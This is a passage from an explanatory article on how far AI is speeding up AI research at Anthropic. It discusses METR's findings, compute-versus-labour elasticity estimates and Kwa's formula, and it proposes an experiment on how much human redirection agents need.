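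However, some evidence suggests that progress extends beyond neatly defined problems. On Anthropic's least-specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. These figures come from Anthropic and cover only coding. Benchmarks can also understate progress once models answer almost everything correctly, and Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching that point.

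In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research. He changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips, because a shortage of compute could still slow research later, and some algorithms may only work in larger training runs.

### People are still in the loop

METR's estimate counts against the most pessimistic views about compute. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and λ = 0.5, even unlimited labour would make progress only 1.4 times as fast. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, at least one of those values is too low. But Anthropic's supply of chips also kept growing, so the estimate doesn't show what labour can do with a fixed amount of compute.

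The evidence that AI can replace people is much weaker. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Nearly all the measured gain therefore comes from people working with AI. A doubling means that people and AI together achieve twice what the company achieved before, not that agents could have produced the extra output alone.

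In Kwa's formula, research output depends on the other work that people do. If that work falls to zero, so does output, however much code the agents write. This is an assumption, and agents may learn to do the other work too. To find out how much of it they can already do, a company could give matched groups of agents the same research programme, vary how often people step in to redirect them, and compare what each group has found after several months.
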